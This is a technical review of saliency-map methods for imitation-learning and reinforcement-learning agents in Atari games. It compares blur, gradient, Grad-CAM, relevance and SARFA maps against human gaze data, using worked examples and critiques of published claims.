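# Saliency maps for imitation learning agents in Atari games

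## Imitation learning in Atari games and the recording of human gaze

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the regions of an image to which a neural network's output is sensitive. Researchers draw these maps for programs that play Atari video games to identify which parts of the screen a program uses. Many of these programs learn by imitation, training on recordings of play instead of on the game's score. Some recordings include the players' eye movements. Researchers can compare this gaze data with the program's saliency maps, and can also use it during training to push the program towards the places where people looked.

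In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on recordings of people playing the game. One network learned from the play alone. The other was also trained on maps of human gaze, with a penalty for low internal activity where the players looked. They then computed a heat map for each network. The ball lights up only on the gaze-trained network's map, and they concluded that only this agent had learned to focus on the ball as the human did.

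That conclusion may be right, but it combines several claims. A heat map is a measurement of one network on one input. Whether it shows what an agent "looks at", and whether that explains how the agent plays, depends on what the researchers measured, which network they measured, and what looking could mean for a program without eyes.

### The game as the network receives it

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how the agent sends a joystick action to the interface, which passes it to an emulator of the console and returns the new screen and any change in score. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button,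 which makes 18 actions. Many games use fewer; in Breakout, for example, the paddle moves only sideways.

Castro reports a growing sense that the Atari benchmark is "saturated", since agents already play many games better than people, but it remains in use. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Agents trained for a single game still ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

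The network receives a reduced version of the screen that a person sees. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the format that most later work follows. They turned the 210 by 160 pixel picture grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84, then gave the network the last four such frames as a stack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Agents usually choose an action only on every fourth frame, so a stack of four covers about a quarter of a second of play.

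### From pixels to a choice of action

The networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern the filter matches. The next layer slides its own filters over those feature maps.

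Much Atari work reuses the layers of DQN, a game-playing network that DeepMind published in its standard form in 2015. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) lists them: 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, then 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move two, then 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move one. Each side of an 84 by 84 pixel input shrinks to (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions, then to (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9, then to (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7. The last convolutional layer thus has 64 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell depends on a patch of 36 by 36 input pixels.

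In the papers' pictures, an overlay of this last layer's activity stretches 49 numbers over 7,056 pixels, so it can highlight a part of the screen but cannot single out a ball that covers a few pixels.

After the convolutional layers come fully connected ones, which combine all the cells into one raw number per action, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

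If the logits for left, right and staying put are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities. A map that records changes in logits can therefore highlight a spot that has no effect on the choice of action.

### Three ways to learn from a recording

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as supervised learning. The training data are pairs of a frame s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, and training adjusts the network's weights to minimise −Σ log P(a | s) over all pairs. The network does not play during training, and it never receives the score.

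A network that predicts the demonstrator's actions well may still play badly. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), who recorded the gaze dataset that Saran and colleagues used, trained BC networks on 20 games. The paper's supplement shows that the Breakout network matched the human's action 80.7 percent of the time. Always guessing the most frequent action gives 80.0 percent. The network averaged 1.3 points a game, against about 440 for the people it copied. It received single frames rather than a stack, so it could not tell whether the ball was rising or falling, which probably explains part of the failure.

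BC needs to know which buttons the demonstrator pressed, and a video of someone playing does not contain that. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, introduced, infers the missing actions:

1. The agent plays at random and records each state, its own action and the state that followed.
2. From these records it trains an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action led from one state to the next.
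3. The model goes through the demonstration and labels each transition with the most probable action.
4. The agent runs behavioural cloning on the labelled demonstration.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) builds on the method for robots. The method's weak point is its inverse model, because every later step inherits that model's errors. Saran and colleagues found that BCO could not learn an accurate inverse model for up to seven of their 20 games. In those games, the agent without gaze scored zero, and adding gaze did not make up for the inaccurate action labels.

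T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, works differently. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted agents that could outdo their demonstrators, so they did not copy actions at all. They ranked whole games from worst to best and trained a reward network, which assigns a single number r(s) to a game state. For a snippet A from a worse game and a snippet B from a better one, let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of r(s) over each. The network's probability that B is the better snippet is

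P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

and training pushes this probability up for pair after pair. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen, because otherwise the network could have read the ranking off the display. They then trained a separate agent to collect as much of the learned reward as possible, over 50 million frames of its own play, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). Most of their Atari demonstrations came from half-trained PPO agents. Saran and colleagues used human games instead, ranked by score.

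In T-REX, one network learns from human demonstrations and another plays the game. The table shows the three methods as Saran and colleagues set them up.

| Method | Input to the network that learns from people | Output of that network | Last feature map | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | one frame | a probability for each action | 21 × 21 | the same network |
| BCO | four frames | a probability for each action | 7 × 7 | the same network |
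| T-REX | four frames | one number, the reward | 7 × 7 | a separate PPO agent |

The two Breakout heat maps with the bright and the dark ball are maps of T-REX reward networks, which score the state of the game. The PPO agent that moves the paddle has its own weights and was trained on neither the human games nor the gaze data. It may well respond to the ball whichever reward network it was trained with, but the heat maps don't show whether it does.

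Estimating how well a game is going also requires different information from playing it. Brown and colleagues mapped their Breakout reward network on the frame it rated highest, and most of the weight was on the remaining bricks, with some on the ball and paddle. That makes sense for estimating progress, but a player that responded mainly to the bricks would miss the ball.

### Recording where players look

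Atari-HEAD contains 117 hours of play by four amateurs who knew the games, with almost 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. An eye tracker recorded the players' gaze 1,000 times a second. Sessions lasted 15 minutes, and players rested for at least 15 minutes between sessions. The average tracking error at the end of a session was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, on a screen about 45 degrees wide.

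Unusually, the game stops at every frame until the player presses a key. A player who holds a key down gets continuous play at 20 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because people take roughly a quarter of a second to react. In their example from Breakout, running at its normal 60 frames a second, the player should move left but does so 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, later. The player loses the ball, and the recording pairs "left" with the wrong frame, which is very harmful to behavioural cloning.

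Pausing also raised the scores. The Breakout average was about 440, compared with about 32 for the human players in DeepMind's 2015 study, who played at full speed. But pausing also means that the gaze data come from people who could stop the game to look around. In one frame of Frostbite, a player needed a single fixation (a moment in which the eye rests on one spot) and 217 milliseconds. In a more crowded frame, the player looked at several things in turn for 1,158 milliseconds before moving. In live play, the player would have had to leave some of them unchecked.

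Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, got low scores from behavioural cloning on the dataset. They suspected that the demonstrators had played suboptimally, and recorded their own demonstrations. The original demonstrators' scores make that explanation unlikely, at least for most of the games.

### From fixations to gaze maps

An eye tracker delivers points, and a network needs something it can compare with an image. The usual step is to blur each fixation into a soft spot with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, and to add up the spots. For fixations at positions g(1), g(2) and so on, the value of the gaze map at pixel x is

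G(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − g(k)‖² / 2σ²),

scaled so that the whole map sums to one. The width σ allows for tracking error and for the size of the area that the eye sees sharply. Zhang and colleagues set it to one degree, about 1.4 centimetres on their screen. With the whole screen squeezed into 84 by 84 pixels, that is some two pixels across and three down, far finer than the 7 by 7 cells of a last convolutional layer.

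There is no single correct way to build a gaze map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues combine gaze from the current frame with gaze from earlier and later frames, reasoning that players remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what is about to matter. In their Atari work, they multiply the weight by 0.7 for each frame of distance, so a glance three frames away counts about a third as much as one in the current frame.

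Many studies train a second network to predict gaze instead of using recorded gaze directly. Zhang and colleagues' network takes four frames and returns a probability for every pixel, and it is trained separately for each game. Saran and colleagues used such networks because some rival methods need a gaze map while the agent is playing, when no person is at the screen, and they wanted to use the same maps for every method. The networks can also predict gaze for frames that no person played, which let Saran and colleagues compare predicted human gaze with a reinforcement learning agent's maps on frames from the agent's own games.

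The gaze predictions are good, but less exact than their average AUC of 0.971 across the 20 games suggests. AUC is roughly the chance that a pixel where someone looked gets a higher value than a pixel where nobody did, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of a game screen is easy to rule out, which raises the score. The correlation between predicted and recorded maps was 0.58 in Breakout and 0.45 in Ms. Pacman. Those networks were trained on 80 percent of the data, whereas in their smallest experiments Saran and colleagues trained the gaze predictor on the same 15 minutes of play as the agent. In a paper that uses predicted gaze, a panel labelled "human gaze" may be one network's estimate, shown next to a saliency map of another network.

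### Three things called attention

Papers in this field use the word "attention" for three things that do not always match: where a person looks, where a layer of a network is active, and what a network's output depends on.

An eye tracker records where a person looks, which psychologists call overt attention. Covert attention is attention to something the person isn't looking at, or to something in memory. For example, a Breakout player who watches the ball still knows where the paddle is. Saran and colleagues infer that whatever a player looks at is important, and that other things may be important too. The first inference is slightly overstated, since people also glance at distractions, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede.

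Banayeeanzade and colleagues draw an activation map by taking the absolute values in the last convolutional layer, averaging them across its feature maps, applying a softmax and resizing the result to match the frame. They treat this map as a picture of what the model attends to, but it only shows where that layer is active, and the later layers may weight that activity heavily or not at all. Suppose that a cell over the score display has an activation of 10 and a cell over the ball has an activation of 1, and that the weights leading onward from them are 0 and 5. The map would be brighter at the score than at the ball, even though only the ball's cell affects the output.

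To find out what a network's output depends on, one has to change the input and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) does this by blurring one small region at a time. Saran and colleagues used this method for the Breakout heat maps of the reward networks because it tests the network as a whole. They also print activation maps of a BCO network playing Breakout with and without gaze training, but they point out that these maps show only that the layer they had trained to follow gaze does so.

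## Saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen

The drawback of covering part of a photograph to test a network is that the cover adds something to the picture. A grey square has sharp edges, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives the example that it might make a classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead, because it removes detail and adds little. Blurring still produces frames that the game would never draw, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019).

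Nearly all of the 2018 results of Greydanus and colleagues concern reinforcement learning agents, which learned from the game's score and not from human play. The agents trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) for 40 million frames per game. Their network takes one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time. Four convolutional layers process the frame and feed an LSTM, a recurrent layer that gives the network a memory by carrying a vector of numbers from each frame to the next. The last layer outputs one logit per action and a number estimating how well the game will go.

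### Computing one map

For a frame I, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a width (standard deviation) of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a location c and build a mask M around it, a Gaussian with variance 25: M(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 50). The mask is 1 at c, 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.01 at 15.
3. Blend the two pictures pixel by pixel: I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A. The result is the original frame with a soft smudge at c.
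4. Run the network on I′, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was.
5. Compare the new logits z′ with the original logits z. The saliency of the location is S(c) = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))², summed over all actions a.
6. Repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the frame as colour.

A 2017 workshop version of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives the 3 in the first step as a variance, which would make the blur much weaker. The xaitk-saliency tutorial *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which recomputes the maps with the original Breakout agent, uses 3 as the standard deviation.

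A blur of that width leaves a single bright pixel with about 2 percent of its brightness at the centre, and a ball of a few pixels practically vanishes. Inside a large area of even colour, the blur changes nothing, because averaging identical pixels gives the same value. A dark patch on the map can therefore mean either that the network's output does not depend on that part of the screen or that the blur did not change that part.

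The grid has 80/5 = 16 locations in each direction, so a map takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs of the network in addition to the run on the untouched frame. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400. The coarse grid misses little because the masks overlap. Except near the right and bottom edges, every pixel is within two pixels of a grid point both horizontally and vertically, and the mask there is still at least 0.85. But a saliency video of 2,000 frames, the length that Greydanus and colleagues used, needs 512,000 extra runs.

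Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the method on DQN agents using slightly larger frames and an older graphics card. A map took 22.8 seconds with the blur radius, which also sets the grid spacing, at one pixel, 5.8 seconds at two pixels, and 1.0 second at five. Even one second per map is too slow to follow a game live, because the agent makes about 15 decisions a second.

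### A worked example and a flaw

Suppose a network chooses between left, stay and right, and its logits for the current frame are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The table shows the result of blurring three regions.

| Region blurred | Logits | Probabilities (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 78.6, 17.5, 3.9 | |
| ball | 0.8, 1.1, −1.0 | 39.8, 53.7, 6.6 | 0.90 |
| wall | 1.9, 0.5, −1.0 | 76.8, 18.9, 4.2 | 0.005 |
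| score display | 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 78.6, 17.5, 3.9 | 1.50 |

For the ball, the changes are −1.2, 0.6 and 0, so the score is ½ (1.44 + 0.36) = 0.90. For the wall, it is ½ (0.01) = 0.005. The map would show a bright ball and a black wall. That seems right, because blurring the ball changes the action with the highest logit from left to stay. But squaring exaggerates the contrast. Blurring the ball changes the logits about 13 times as much as blurring the wall does, yet the ball's score is 180 times as high. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map does not show whether a region counts for or against the chosen action.

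The saliency score is most misleading in the last row. Blurring the score display raises all three logits by 1, which gives a saliency score of ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, the highest in the table, even though the probability of every action stays the same.

The score can be split to show where this comes from. Let d(a) be the change in the logit of action a, let m be the average of these changes, and let n be the number of actions. Then

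½ Σ d(a)² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ (d(a) − m)².

The first term measures the shift that all logits share, which softmax cancels, so only the second term affects the probabilities. For the ball, the two terms are 0.06 and 0.84, and for the score display they are 1.5 and 0. Subtracting the average change before squaring would remove the flaw.

How often equal shifts occur depends on the network. Behavioural cloning trains a network on the probabilities alone, so the training objective does not fix the common level of its logits, and that level may vary with any part of the screen. Such shifts are more systematic in a DQN agent because its outputs estimate the future score after each action, and anything that makes the position look better raises all of them.

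Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, published this objection with an example from chess. A program makes a move that traps two black pieces, and the white queen plays no part in it. But taking the queen off the board lowers the value of all moves about equally, so the 2018 score marks the queen as important. Their own score, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), starts from the drop Δp in the probability of the chosen action. It then marks down regions whose removal mainly reshuffles the other actions:

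S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the relative probabilities of the other actions before and after the change. For the example above, this gives 0.56 for the ball, 0.03 for the wall and 0 for the score display. The last case does seem to occur in practice. When Huber and colleagues looked at maps for a Ms. Pacman agent, the other methods they tested, including the 2018 one, frequently highlighted the score on the screen, and none of the SARFA maps did.

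Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided counting equal shifts in all the logits by comparing probabilities instead, but they found that logits gave sharper maps. This is probably because, when a network gives one action a probability of 99.9 percent, a blur can change the logits a lot while barely changing the probabilities. A map based on probabilities would then be almost black, even though the network's output depends on the frame.

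### Maps of a policy, a value and a reward

The map described so far is a policy map: it shows where a blur changes the raw numbers behind the choice of action. In an actor-critic agent, the part that chooses actions is the actor. The critic is the part that returns the extra number, V, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the expected total of future rewards if the agent keeps playing as it does. For a single number the score becomes

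S(c) = ½ (V − V′)².

Each run of the network returns both the logits and V, so the same 256 runs produce both maps. Greydanus and colleagues draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red, often on the same frame.

Blue regions affect the agent's choice of action, while red regions affect its estimate of how the game will go. That estimate helps train the actor but is not used to select actions during play. In Space Invaders, the blue map highlighted one alien while the agent was lining up its shot, and the red map highlighted the same alien once the agent had fired and a reward was due. Explaining why the ship moved therefore requires the blue map. However, the best-known claim from these pictures, that the Breakout agent aims to dig a tunnel through the bricks, is based largely on the red map.

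An overlay also doesn't show whether its saliency map was made from the frame beneath it. In xaitk-saliency's tutorial, the code that draws the still picture of Breakout lays the two maps from frame 688 over frame 1070, apparently because someone changed the video's starting frame but not the line that draws the still.

For the T-REX reward networks, Saran and colleagues describe the score as how much blurring the image changes the network's output. The output is again a single number, the reward r, so the corresponding formula is ½ (r − r′)². The resulting map shows where blurring changes the reward the network assigns to a game state.

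With one output there are no other logits to shift, but a bright region on a reward map still may not affect which game the network ranks higher. T-REX learns only from comparisons between two snippets of equal length. If a fixed part of the screen, such as a side wall, adds the same amount to the reward of every frame, it adds the same total to both snippets and doesn't affect the comparison. Blurring it would still change r and make the region bright on the map.

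Brown and colleagues had already mapped their reward networks, and they credit the method to Greydanus and colleagues, but their procedure was different. They covered a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with the game's background colour, moved it one pixel at a time over each of the four stacked frames, and added up the absolute changes in reward. An 84 by 84 frame has 82 × 82 = 6,724 such positions. In Breakout, covering part of the wall with the background colour makes it look as if the ball has already knocked a hole there, which blurring does not do. Two maps whose method is credited to the same 2018 paper may therefore show responses to quite different changes.

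In Pong, their reward network responded mainly to the ball, with some response to the paddles. But it had wrongly learned from its demonstrations to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. The agent trained on this reward did better than its weak demonstrators but still lost by an average of two points. So a saliency map can highlight the places where a person would look even when the network evaluates what is there poorly.

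### The comparison with gradient maps

Before 2018, saliency maps for game-playing networks usually showed the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Greydanus and colleagues developed their blurring method because they found gradient maps hard to interpret, especially over whole games. In their published comparison on a frame of Breakout, the gradient map is scattered, while the blur map forms compact patches.

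They explain the difference by the direction of change. For small changes,

z′(a) − z(a) ≈ Σ g(x) · (I′(x) − I(x)),

where g(x) is the gradient of the logit z(a) at pixel x and the sum runs over all pixels. A blur score therefore combines the gradients of many neighbouring pixels, each weighted by how much the blur alters that pixel. A gradient map treats each pixel separately, and the change that would move the output fastest is often a speckle that resembles nothing in the game. The blur restricts the question to one kind of change that a person can picture, namely that the position of something becomes less certain.

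This is a reasonable argument for the blur, but the comparison is based on how the maps look. A blur map has to be smooth because it comes from 256 overlapping blurred patches, while a gradient map has a separate value for each of 6,400 pixels. The smoothness makes a blur map easier to read, but it doesn't mean the map describes the network more accurately.

The notebook published with *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* also scales the brightness of the gradient maps and the blur maps differently. The factors, set by hand, are 1 for the actor and 15 for the critic in the gradient maps, and 200 and 100 in the blur maps, so the brightness of the blue relative to the red was partly a choice. The actor's gradient map also weights each action's gradient by its logit, so an action with a logit near zero hardly affects the map. Adding a constant to all logits would change this map even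 though the policy would stay the same.

### How the maps change during training

Greydanus and colleagues saved a copy of each network every ten million frames of training and made saliency maps for all the copies on the same frames. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused. Later, the policy map focused on the ball and the paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner of the wall. Half-trained Space Invaders agents responded to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to be firing upwards without aiming. The fully trained agent responded to individual targets, including the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen. In Pong, the maps shifted only slightly towards the ball.

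The sequence is consistent with an agent first learning what matters and then how to use it, but the frames came from games that the fully trained agents had played. A half-trained Breakout agent rarely gets as far as a nearly finished tunnel, so its unfocused map may reflect an unfamiliar situation as much as a lack of skill. The untrained network at the start of each series has random weights, so its map describes a random function. It would help to also see each network's maps for frames from its own games.

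### The Pong agent and the ball

The trained Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. In the saliency maps, the agent's own paddle was bright while the ball was approaching, and almost everything else was dark, even the ball. After the shot, only the region around the ball was bright. Because of these maps, Greydanus and colleagues abandoned the view they had formed from watching the agent play, which was that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

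They inferred that the agent had memorised a routine. The ball and the opponent in this version of Pong are fully deterministic, so the same series of moves always leads to the same result, and an agent that has learned the series has little need to check where the ball is. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one opponent. In the 2017 workshop version they wrote that determinism was "probably" why the agent attended to so little besides its paddle, but in 2018 they dropped the "probably".

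The earlier wording was better, because the network's memory could also explain the dark spot. The method blurs only the current frame, so the LSTM still holds information from earlier frames, and the path of a ball flying in a straight line is easy to extrapolate from those. An agent that tracked the ball closely throughout the rally could therefore produce the same dark spot. The map supports the narrower claim that the latest image of the ball adds little to what the network already holds. The bright paddle fits this explanation too. During training the agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so its own paddle may be harder to predict from memory than the ball.

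The bright ball after the shot is also ambiguous. Greydanus and colleagues say it makes sense because neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. This explains a value map well, since the ball's flight now decides the point. On a policy map, a bright ball would be odd, because it would mean the ball strongly influences a choice that no longer matters.

Changing the ball's speed or the opponent's habits in mid-rally could show whether the agent tracks the ball or has memorised a routine. A memorised routine would fail after the change, while an agent that tracks the ball might cope. Greydanus and colleagues did not report such a test. They did run a controlled check of the method in another setting, where they planted hint pixels that gave away the right action and confirmed that the maps highlighted those pixels.

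The meaning of a dark ball in an imitation learning agent's saliency map depends on what else the network receives. The behavioural cloning network of Saran and colleagues has no memory and takes a single frame, so blurring out the ball leaves it with no other record of the ball's position. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on the ball in that frame. Their other networks take four frames. Blurring only the newest would leave the ball visible in the other three, while blurring all four would remove both its position and its motion, so the two methods could produce different maps.

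### A first test of memory

Greydanus and colleagues knew that a map of the current frame leaves out the memory, so they also tried a version of their method on it. The LSTM's memory is a list of numbers with no position on the screen, so it can't be blurred. Instead, they shrank all of its numbers by 1 percent and measured how much the policy changed. This gives one value per frame, which makes a curve over the course of a game rather than a map.

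In Pong and Breakout, the curve peaked just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders they found no clear pattern. The peak would fit an agent that uses remembered positions to time its return, as the alternative account of the Pong map requires. But they called the result preliminary and noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In the last frames before contact, moving left and moving right have very different consequences, and a small change of any kind could alter the agent's choice. Making an equally small change to the features of the current frame and comparing the two curves would show whether the policy is more sensitive to changes in memory.

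Another difficulty is that the test changes the memory very little. Shrinking every number by 1 percent preserves their relative sizes, so if the network stores the ball's course in those relative sizes, the test barely alters that information. Replacing the memory with one from a different moment in the game would test more directly whether the agent uses what it has stored.

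## Maps made from gradients, activations and built-in attention

Blurring a frame hundreds of times to find which regions a network's output depends on is slow. Some other methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, and some agents contain a layer that produces a map as they play. These maps often disagree even when computed correctly, because they measure different quantities. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how.

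Suppose the last layer of a Breakout network has four units, which respond to the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. The logit for each action, left or right, is a weighted sum of the units' activations. Each activation equals the brightness of its region, except that the ball unit's activation is capped at 1. The ball has a brightness of 2, so its unit's activation is 1.

| Region | Activation | Weight for left | Weight for right | Gradient | Relevance | Masking | SARFA |
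|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 |
| paddle | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| bricks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| score display | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The logits are 3.5 for left and 1.0 for right, so the network goes left with 92 percent probability. The last four columns give each region's score for that action. The bricks have the highest activation, the paddle has the highest gradient, and the ball scores highest in the other three columns.

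### Where a layer is active

The activation column is an activation map reduced to four numbers. The bricks unit is the most active, but both its weights are 0, so the other four methods give the bricks a score of 0.

Activation maps also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Most of these networks apply ReLU after each convolutional layer, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values as they are. In such a network, multiplying the weights and bias that produce a feature map by ten and dividing the weights leading onward from it by ten leaves the logits unchanged for every possible frame, so the agent plays identically. But that feature map is now ten times as strong, and the activation map may highlight a different object. Gradient, masking and blur maps stay the same, because they depend only on how the output changes with the input.

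A dark cell on an activation map may also matter. If a ball detector is inactive because the ball has left the screen, that inactivity may be why the agent stays put.

### Gradients with respect to pixels

A gradient map for action a gives each pixel x the value |∂z(a)/∂I(x)|. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives this map from a linear approximation of the network's output, which is accurate only for inputs close to the current frame.

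The ball's gradient is 0 in the example because a slightly brighter or darker ball still gives an activation of 1. Removing the ball would cut the logit for left from 3.5 to 1.5, but the gradient doesn't show this because it measures only the effect of very small changes. SmoothGrad makes the maps less speckled by averaging the gradient over many copies of the frame with random noise added. It would help here only if the noise were strong enough to push the ball's brightness below 1.

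Pixel-level maps can also look much the same for different outputs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produces nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. In a game, the map for the action "left" could similarly look like the map for "right".

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the solution that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed. It combines the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last, with gradients:

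1. For each feature map A(k), take the gradient of the logit z(a) with respect to each of its N cells and average: α(k) = (1/N) Σ ∂z(a)/∂A(k, i, j).
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ α(k) · A(k, i, j)), with the sum running over all feature maps k.
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the frame.

With DQN's layers, the result is a 7 by 7 grid that shows where the features that on average raise the logit are active. Multiplying a feature map by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the result, because α(k) falls by the same factor.

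Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU in the second step to show only evidence in favour of a class. As *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out, a negative weight turns the strongest activation in a feature map into its most negative value, which the ReLU then sets to zero. An enemy that makes an agent less likely to go left can therefore be missing from the map for going left.

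The averaging in Grad-CAM's first step causes a more serious problem in Atari games. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method for networks that average each feature map just before the output. In those networks, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. Atari networks usually pass the cells to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position, so the gradients can differ between cells and averaging discards those differences.

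Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, so it can miss the one object that determines the agent's move. Suppose a feature map responds to the ball, and the paddle is in the middle of the map's seven columns. A ball to the right of the paddle adds 1 to the logit for right, a ball to the left subtracts 1, and a ball straight above has no effect. The gradients across the columns are −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0. Grad-CAM therefore gives this feature map no weight, and the ball stays dark on the saliency map wherever it is. Multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient would give a ball on the right its correct score of 1.

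### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output itself among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts at the output, whose relevance is the logit, and works backwards. A unit k with relevance R(k) passes to each unit i that feeds it the share

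R(i←k) = R(k) · a(i)w(i, k) / Σ a(h)w(h, k),

where a(i) is the activation of unit i, w(i, k) is the weight from i to k, and the sum runs over all units h that feed k. The relevance of a unit is the sum of the shares it receives. In this way the total stays the same from layer to layer. In the example, the logit of 3.5 splits into 2 for the ball, 0.5 for the paddle, 0 for the bricks and 1 for the score display.

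A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each input, while a relevance map shows how much of the present output the method attributes to each input. Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints, chiefly that the total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. Several rules satisfy these constraints, and the attribution depends on which one is used. One common rule passes relevance only along positive contributions, so no region can count against an action. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the method to tissue images and, for the fully connected layer, uses a rule that adds a constant to the magnitude of the denominator. This keeps the shares from becoming extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but some relevance is lost.

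### Removing whole objects

Iyer and colleagues found pixel maps hard to read and scored whole objects instead. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and runs the network again. The score is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a),

where s is the original frame, s′ is the frame without the object, and Q is a DQN agent's estimate of the future score after action a. A positive w means that the object raises the estimate, and a negative w that it lowers it. The cost grows with the number of objects, which is usually small.

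Masking can create frames that the game might show, such as a Ms. Pacman maze with one fewer ghost. But a Breakout screen without a paddle is as unnatural as any blurred frame. The method also can only score objects for which someone has stored a picture.

In the example, masking gives the same scores as relevance propagation because the logit is a plain sum. The two methods differ when one input can substitute for another. Suppose the ball unit adds up the ball's brightness in two stacked frames, 1 in each, but its activation is still capped at 1. Masking the ball in either frame leaves the activation at 1, so each frame's ball scores 0. Relevance propagation gives each a score of 1, and masking both together gives a score of 2. The zeros are correct, but they measure only the effect of removing one item at a time.

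### Effects on the chosen action

In the example, masking gives the score display a saliency of 1, although the display raises both logits equally and doesn't affect the choice. SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed for this case, gives it 0. SARFA is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, the drop in the probability of the chosen action. An equal shift in the logits doesn't change that probability, so Δp is 0, while K has its highest value of 1. Their ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0 whenever either value is 0. Puri and colleagues also tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum on 100 chess puzzles in which experts had marked the important pieces, and the harmonic mean matched the experts best.

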